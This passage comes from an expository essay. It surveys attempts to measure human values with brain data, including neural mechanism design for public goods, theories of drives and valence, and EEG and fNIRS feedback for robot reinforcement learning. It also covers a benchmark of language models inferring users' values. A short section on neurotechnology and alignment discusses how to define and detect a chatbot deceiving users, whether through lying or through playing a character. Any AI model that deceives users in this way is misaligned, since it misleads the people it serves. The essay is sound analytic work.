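People pay more when their report disagrees with the scan. Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time. Someone with a high value pays an average of 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 if they report it honestly, and 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 if they lie. Someone with a low value pays an average of nothing if they are honest and $10 if they lie. Honesty is therefore cheaper on average for both, even though the classifier is wrong 40% of the time.

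If the classifier's accuracy is p, a person with a high value pays 16 − 15p if honest and 50p − 20 if lying, so honesty costs less when p is above 36/65, or about 55%. For a person with a low value, honesty costs less whenever the classifier does at least as well as chance. A poor classifier is enough because the designer can make the penalties large.

A final adjustment changes everyone's tax by the same amount so that the taxes exactly cover the cost. Among the five neighbours, those who value the guard at $9 then pay $7.80 on average and those who value it at $1 pay 80 cents, so all five expect to gain.

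Participants truthfully reported 99.5% of high values and 96.5% of low ones, and the groups achieved 93% of the benefit that a fully informed planner could have achieved. The best possible rule without brain data would have achieved 23%. In his doctoral thesis, Krajbich (2011) extended the theory to other kinds of group decision and showed that even a mildly informative signal is enough. The signal can come from something other than a brain scanner, perhaps pupil size.

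However, the experiment is better evidence of what people believed than of what the scanner could detect. The researchers had told participants to expect 60% accuracy, based on an earlier experiment, and had explained that honesty would earn them the most. Participants guessed that accuracy would be 64%, but it was 56%, only one and a half standard errors above chance. At 56%, honesty still costs slightly less than lying, but a neighbour who values the guard at $1 would pay $1.64 on average and so would be better off staying out.

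People also face a lot of risk that the averages don't show. Even at 60% accuracy, an honest person with a low value has a 40% chance of being charged $30, before the final adjustment, for something worth about $1 to them. The experiment reduced this risk by paying people their average over 50 rounds, but a town that builds one bridge has only one round.

For Kross's purposes, the main limitation is that the researchers assigned the values. The classifier distinguished two ranges of dollar amounts that people had just read on a screen, and it may have detected responses to the numbers themselves. Whether the group bought the good also depended only on the reports, not on the classifier's output. Caltech quotes Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagining that a government could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from a highway instead of holding a vote on it. That would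 be much harder, because the scan would have to measure how much the highway was worth to each person, with no assigned value to check the result against.

### Drives, valence and values

Researchers might not need to measure people's response to every highway and forest if they knew the basic motives behind those responses. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose dividing human values into three parts: the drives that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. For the first part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend heavily on structures deep in the brain that all mammals have.

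Sarma and Hay want to give AI systems a starting point for learning what people value from their behaviour. A machine that began with roughly the right assumptions would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They also think apparent conflicts of values may disappear once people identify what they want. If one friend wants an Indian restaurant because she likes spicy food and another wants an Italian one because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant could satisfy both.

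The restaurant example works because noodles can be spicy, so one meal can satisfy both friends. If one friend wanted a lively place and the other a silent one, knowing their motives would only make the conflict clearer. The proposal also depends heavily on its third part. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that cooks the family's cat because it is nutritious. A system for care might explain why the family loves the cat, but people can care for pigs too, and culture largely determines which animals they eat. Kross's test needs this kind of detail because two people with the same seven drives can rank two portraits differently.

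The neuroscience behind the list is disputed too. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) calls for an organised effort to repeat the "linchpin" experiments on human values, those on which many other conclusions depend. It gives the nature of emotion as an example. Panksepp thought that emotions come from inherited brain programs, whereas Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct them from what they have learned, and that many of the older studies are unreliable. If Barrett is right, a theory of values may not be able to treat fear and care as separate parts.

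Their proposal seems sensible, especially because different teams can reach different conclusions from the same scans. The conflicting results on environmental values would be a good place to start. One laboratory could scan the same people while they considered real and hypothetical payments for the same parks, with enough parks to show whether the vmPFC signal is absent, reversed or just hard to detect.

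Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested a simpler account than seven drives, in which the brain plausibly computes a single quantity called valence, roughly how good or bad something seems, and uses it to rate most of its decisions and predictions. Preferences would then be patterns that valence produces. A good argument for this is that a person can't act on every motive at once. A hungry man who sees a child fall into a river can't both finish his lunch and jump in, so something has to weigh food against duty. The signals for snacks and charities also overlap, as we would expect if the brain used a common currency.

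In an online exchange about Worley's agenda, a commenter accepted that the brain may well compute such a currency but denied that it is what people mean by values. On this view, values are patterns in a person's behaviour that we can only describe at a higher level, much as a country's inflation rate is a pattern in many prices. A man who values honesty may feel a strong pull towards a convenient lie, and his valence at that moment could favour the lie. We still say he values honesty because of how he acts over many years, what he regrets and what he teaches his children.

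Worley replied that the higher level matters but isn't enough, because it doesn't explain how neurons produce the things we call values. He also thought it safer to assume that alignment researchers need to understand this structure, since they may not be able to trust a machine that learns values if they don't know what it is supposed to learn.

An experiment could test part of Worley's claim. If there is a single currency, a donation and a snack that someone likes equally should produce the same signal, and that signal should still match their choices when the two are hard to compare. Current evidence doesn't establish this, and even if it did, the commenter could accept the single currency and still say that values are something else. Worley's valence would be enough to predict which portrait someone will choose this afternoon, but the commenter seems right that it wouldn't show whether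 someone values honesty, because a scan of one moment leaves out most of the evidence.

### From preferences to values

If someone solved all these problems and could measure every preference without error, some preferences would still be poor guides to what is valuable, even for the person who has them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews objections to the assumption that a machine that satisfies people's preferences also respects their values. One comes from Amartya Sen, who observed that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A girl whose village has never let girls attend school may sincerely not want to go, and a more accurate scan would only measure that preference more precisely.

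Li also discusses thin and thick values. A thin value records only that someone prefers one thing to another, while a thick one includes why it deserves support. "I prefer this nurse" is thin, but "this nurse is honest with patients" gives a reason that others can examine. A preference ordering is designed to record only thin values. Kross's neural explanation would add causes, such as a memory or an advertisement, but a cause isn't necessarily a justification. If a scan showed that a man's dislike of a politician came from an advertisement, we would still have to decide whether the advertisement had given him a good reason.

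Some values also belong to groups or professions. In Li's example, nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, while both follow shared principles such as respecting patients' autonomy. If a hospital averaged its staff's preferences, it could lose the differences between the two roles. It could also adopt a policy that breaks a shared principle, for instance if most staff preferred not to ask for consent because it was quicker.

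### Comparing one person with another

A town council has room for either a playground or a car park. Anna values the playground at 10 and the car park at 4, Ben values them at 1 and 3, and both value leaving the land empty at 0. The playground has the higher total, 11 to 7. But each person's scale has its own unit, so the council can rescale each person's values without describing that person's preferences any less accurately. If it rescales them so that each person's favourite counts as 1, the playground gets 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and the car park gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the car park now has the higher total.

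Measuring their choices more accurately wouldn't help. The logit rule expresses values in units of the noise in a person's own choices, so a larger number may only mean that Anna chooses more consistently. The council could use rankings alone, but Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

The size of an fMRI response depends partly on things like blood vessels, age and caffeine, so it isn't a reliable shared unit for comparing preferences between people. Counting the pulses of individual neurons would avoid some of this problem, but we would still have to assume that equal firing in two brains means equally strong preferences. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could prove such a comparison between people.

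Still, people make these comparisons all the time. We are confident that a man with a severe burn is worse off than one with a paper cut, partly because we know their bodies work in similar ways. If Anna's and Ben's brains are alike, much stronger activity in hers could be some evidence that she cares more. Brain data could therefore improve comparisons for someone who already accepts that similar brains have similar experiences, but the data can't establish that assumption.

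Economists often avoid the problem by adding up the dollars people would pay, as Krajbich and colleagues did, but that is also a moral choice. Suppose a millionaire would pay $900 to keep his view, and 80 poor tenants would each pay $10 for a playground that blocks it. The view is then worth $100 more than the playground by this measure. The tenants may care far more about the playground than the millionaire does about his view, but have less money to offer for it.

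### From what people want to what they ought to do

In 1740, David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Preference measurements describe only what is the case. Even if scans showed that nearly everyone would rather save one child whose photograph they have seen than ten children they know only as a number, it wouldn't follow that a charity should save the one. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as "charities ought to do what most people prefer", which no brain scan can confirm.

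Someone who accepts that premise will find the measurements very useful. People who hold other moral theories also need facts about preferences, if only to know what will make others miserable. Sarma and Hay expect neuroscience and moral philosophy to work together for this kind of reason, and see no need to choose between them.

Joshua Greene has argued, more ambitiously, that neuroscience can show which moral judgements to distrust. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. Greene linked the second judgement to an automatic emotional reaction against using physical force on someone. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether one kills by pushing or by pulling a lever, so he concludes that we should give this reaction less weight.

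The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that all the moral support for Greene's conclusion comes from the claim that force makes no moral difference, which Greene did not get from brain scans. Someone who thinks pushing is worse can accept all of Greene's brain data and keep their judgement.

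## Using brain signals to train or steer machines

Kross wanted an "engineering-ready" measurement. The most direct attempts to use brain signals in engineering train robots with them. A person watches a robot while a decoder estimates from their brain activity whether the robot is doing well, and a learning program uses the estimate to improve the robot.

Developers usually train AI systems on people's preferences without any brain data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and say which is better. Researchers who use brain signals want to save people this effort and to include those who find it hard to speak or move.

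### How a brain signal enters learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which actions lead to the most reward in total. Many such programs keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward to expect after a particular action in a particular situation. After each action, they move this estimate part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γQ′

Here r is the reward the program has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a cup and gets no reward until it has put the cup in the right place. If Q′ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a decoder then finds that the person watching seemed to approve of the movement, the program can use this in three ways:

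1. As a reward. The program adds, say, 0.1 to r, which raises the target to 0.55.
2. As a correction to the estimated value. The program leaves r alone and adds an amount to the target.
3. As a priority. The program stores past movements and learns from them repeatedly. The decoder's output determines how often it replays this one, and the target stays at 0.45.

Adding 0.1 to the reward or to the target gives the same result, so in this simple version the first two methods differ only if the program adds different amounts.

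### Error signals and a simulated arm

When people notice an error, the voltage at their scalp changes in a characteristic way. This change, called an error-related potential, happens automatically, so the person doesn't have to press anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) turned this signal into a reward for a simulated robot arm.

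The EEG recordings came from an earlier experiment, in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes did something unexpected. A neural network learned to recognise from these recordings when a person had seen an error, and the researchers tested it on people whose recordings it had not seen. For most people, it was right 70% to 90% of the time. The reward from the brain signals was one minus the estimated probability of an error, so a movement with a 20% probability of being an error earned 0.8. The researchers multiplied this reward by a weight and combined it with the ordinary rewards.

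The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The table shows the arm's performance in the last third of its training. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path.

| Rewards used in training | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, with a penalty for collisions | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
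| The same, plus the brain signal | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus rewards for following the ideal path | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues describe the brain signal as comparable to the hand-designed rewards in the last row. Success rates had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so the gap between 39% and 54% is hard to interpret. The gain over the first row is large, but some of it may come from rewarding the arm more often. Training another arm on shuffled recordings would show how much.

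The experiment also can't show that the arm learned what these 12 people prefer, because none of them ever saw it. The researchers replayed old recordings of their responses while the simulated arm moved. For the recordings to give any information about the arm, some rule had to decide when to play a recording of an error, and the arm could learn only what that rule already contained. Kim and colleagues suggest that people like a robot to keep a safe distance from obstacles even if this takes longer. That is plausible, but any such preference the arm learned must have come from the researchers' rule.

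### Blood oxygen and robot performance

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and estimates blood oxygen in the front of the brain from the light that comes back. The equipment fits in a headband and tolerates movement fairly well, but the signal lags five to seven seconds behind the event that caused it.

A group at Tufts University has written three papers working towards a robot that learns from fNIRS. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people were only watching, the program in control sometimes switched from good moves to bad ones. Classifiers then used the fNIRS signal to estimate how well the program was doing, and scored about 77% on average with two levels of performance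 and 72% with three.

The next paper, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), also had 25 participants and used the same three tasks, but its scores were lower. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The table shows averages across the tasks.

| Test data | Two levels | Three levels |
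|---|---|---|
| People whose other recordings were in the training data | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The classifiers did no better than guessing on new people. Adding some of a new person's data improved the scores by a reported 17% and 41%, but these are relative increases from scores around or below chance.

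Even the figure in the first row may be too high. The classifier used stretches of five to seven seconds that started every second or two, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If the researchers put some stretches in the training set and their neighbours in the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising data it had already seen in training. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem when the same snacks appeared in both sets.

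Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, trained a new simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it down. They used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled a robot arm. The new arm learned from its own practice and from the recorded movements, each paired with the decoder's output. A comparison arm learned from the same movements without that output.

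Using the judgements to correct the estimated value worked best, alone or combined with the other two methods. Using them to set priorities gave a modest improvement, and adding them to the reward made little or no difference. The paper plots these gains as learning curves averaged over five runs but doesn't quantify them. The judgements helped most when the arm received them at the start of its training, and they no longer helped once it was succeeding much more than 20% of the time.

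The researchers think the correction worked best because it influences the arm's behaviour most directly. The amounts they added may explain this better. If the decoder classified a movement as good, the program added the average reward or the average Q of good movements, scaled by the decoder's confidence. In a task where nearly every movement earns the same reward until the arm succeeds, good and bad movements have almost the same average reward, so adding it does little to distinguish them. Their average Q can differ much more.

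When the researchers flipped some of the decoder's outputs, the gain shrank, which is good evidence that the gain depended on those outputs. However, they seem to have trained the decoder on the same people they later used it on. Given the near-chance scores for new people, a robot would probably learn much less from someone the decoder wasn't trained on.

The researchers in these papers labelled the robot's movements as good or bad using near-optimal programs as the standard. They assumed that participants would agree, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and did not train the decoders on participants' own opinions of the robot. If a participant prefers a slow, gentle arm to a fast one, the decoder may learn to treat the movements she likes as mistakes. The method also needs a program that can already do the task to supply the labels.

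### A mistake is less than an ordering

Like the EEG system described earlier that prompts an image generator to try again, most of these systems try to detect whether a person thinks the machine made a mistake. This provides much less information than a preference ordering. Suppose a robot could take any of ten routes to a cup, and a perfect decoder finds that the person watching regards five of them as mistakes. Even if the person prefers every acceptable route to every mistaken one, 14,400 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings remain, because the decoder can't order the routes within either group.

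A decoder's probability of error measures its confidence that an error occurred, not how much the person minds. A decoder could be 99% sure that the robot put a cup down slightly off-centre and only 70% sure that it spilt the coffee. The person's reaction also depends on what they expect. Someone who expects the robot arm to go left may react when it goes right, even if they would have preferred the right-hand route had they thought of it.

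Ordinary human feedback comes closer to an ordering. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, then used the logit rule to fit a reward to their choices. In principle, a brain scan could supply these choices by predicting which clip the person prefers, but the predictions would be very noisy. If a label is right with probability p and its errors are random, it is worth roughly (2p − 1)² of a perfectly accurate label. At the 61% accuracy Smith and colleagues achieved for snacks, about 20 labels are worth one perfectly accurate label. At 80%, which is within the usual range for error signals, about three are.

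An error signal is therefore easier to use but less informative about preferences. Neither robot experiment tested whether an error signal works better than a button press, and Santaniello and colleagues leave comparisons with other kinds of human feedback to future work.

### Inferring the brain's reward function

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's reward function, the rule that determines how rewarding each situation is. This would go further than measuring a preference ordering. If researchers knew how a woman's brain rewards water, sugar and company, they could work out how her ranking of drinks changes when she is thirsty.

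Designers could also choose which human motives to build into a machine. Mineault and colleagues would leave out aggression and power-seeking, and they don't think an AI system should copy human rewards exactly. They draw partly on Sarma and Hay's proposal about mammalian values.

There is good reason to think the brain has something like a reward function. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the difference between the target and Q in the formula above. Learned standards can produce the same response. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when it sings better than expected. The roadmap suggests that people might compute other learned rewards in a similar way, perhaps including aesthetic ones.

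The brain's rewards are harder to write down than a robot's. A robot's programmer usually chooses one fixed reward rule, while a person has separate rewards for food, sleep, affection and much else. The brain generates these rewards internally, so an experimenter can't infer them just from the amount of juice in a cup. Many also shrink as the person gets more of the same thing. The fifth glass of water may be unpleasant even if the first was very enjoyable. Rewards also change over a lifetime, so a reward function that fits someone at 20 may not fit them at 50.

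Researchers can look for the brain's goals by training artificial networks on different tasks and checking which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues doubt that this can currently identify the right goal. On nine sets of visual recordings, the best match between networks and brains has hardly improved in six years. In another study they cite, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners presumably weren't translating from German, so a good match is weak evidence that the brain shares a network's goal.

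Inferring rewards from behaviour has the same problem. A man who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and his choices between the two would be the same in either case. Offering him an escalator could distinguish these explanations. The roadmap recommends collecting recordings designed to tell competing models apart, then following them up with physiological experiments. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, also supports brain-inspired AI safety but says that scientists poorly understand many of the most relevant abilities, including how people balance competing rewards.

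### Whether alignment needs neurotechnology

Some people in AI safety think alignment requires better tools for recording the brain. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that researchers have to define a human behavior such as deception before they can detect it in an AI system, and that the best way to check the definition is to test it on people. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a workshop that explored how neurotechnology might contribute to alignment.

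One reply to the LessWrong post questioned whether a definition of lying has to fit people. A chatbot might give a false answer because it is lying, or because the conversation has led it to play a character who gives false answers. Both mislead the user, but a definition validated in human brains might cover only the first case, while one based on the chatbot's behaviour would cover both. This seems right if the aim is only to prevent chatbots from misleading users, but it gives little help in deciding which behaviour people want.

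Around 2010, another commenter predicted that researchers would have a tentative draft of human-friendly values based on neuroscience before human-level AI got close. Hardly anyone has attempted this. The commenter now thinks neuroscience needs theories and insights that more recordings alone won't supply. A sharper scanner, for example, still wouldn't show which of the smoker's four answers is his real preference.

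In a related exchange, one participant claimed that neuroscience could turn value alignment into a technical problem. Researchers would look for a description of values that covers both brains and AI systems, then use it to translate values from one to the other. The other participant would instead look for structures inside AI systems that work like values and adjust them to match people's preferences, and thought that having to describe brains too only makes the job harder. The first participant replied that adjusting existing values works only if alignment is fairly easy, since an AI system might have no values close enough to ours to adjust.

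A commenter on *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* rejects the premise that alignment is difficult because AI models would struggle to understand human values. This is a strong objection to relying on measurement, since a chatbot can already explain why most people don't want a robot to cook the family cat. If the hard part is getting a system to act on the values it can already describe, a perfect preference ordering would leave most of the problem unsolved.

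Better brain data could even make AI less safe. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026) discusses Michael Bain and Allan McCay's hypothesis that advances in neurotechnology will lead to better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use. If this made advanced AI easier to build, more groups could build it, including careless ones.

### Learning the value or the surface feature

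Much of this debate depends on what people mean by values, but a 2026 review found that most alignment papers treat values as measurable without defining them. The fNIRS experiments show how this can go wrong, since their goal was alignment with the user's preferences, but they measured the robot's performance.

A system can also learn the wrong value from accurate data. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take the time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. The patient's choices therefore fit both a preference for explanations and a preference for family doctors, and an AI assistant could infer either one.

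The benchmark creates this situation by first showing a language model 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user always prefers options that combine one value with one surface feature. For instance, the user might prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of tests in which the model predicts that the user will follow the value. A model that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5.

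Nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 0.30 on average, and all scored below 0.5. They did no better with 40 examples than with 5, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25. The newest of these models are from April 2025, so current models may behave differently.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is wrong, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. It is more worrying that the average rose only to 0.33 in a follow-up experiment, where the researchers removed the ambiguity by explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value.

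The models seem to have trouble working out which value explains a user's choices. They did well on related questions when the researchers told them which values the options represented. People predicted a user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, which is the part the models found hard. It would be useful to know how people score on the full test.

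A brain-based predictor can make the same mistake. Suppose every portrait a woman liked during training showed someone smiling and looking straight at her. Her brain's overall response to each portrait doesn't show whether she liked the smile or the gaze, so a decoder could learn either. To find out, the experimenter has to show her people who smile while looking away and others who look at her without smiling, and see which she chooses, a test that works just as well without a scanner.
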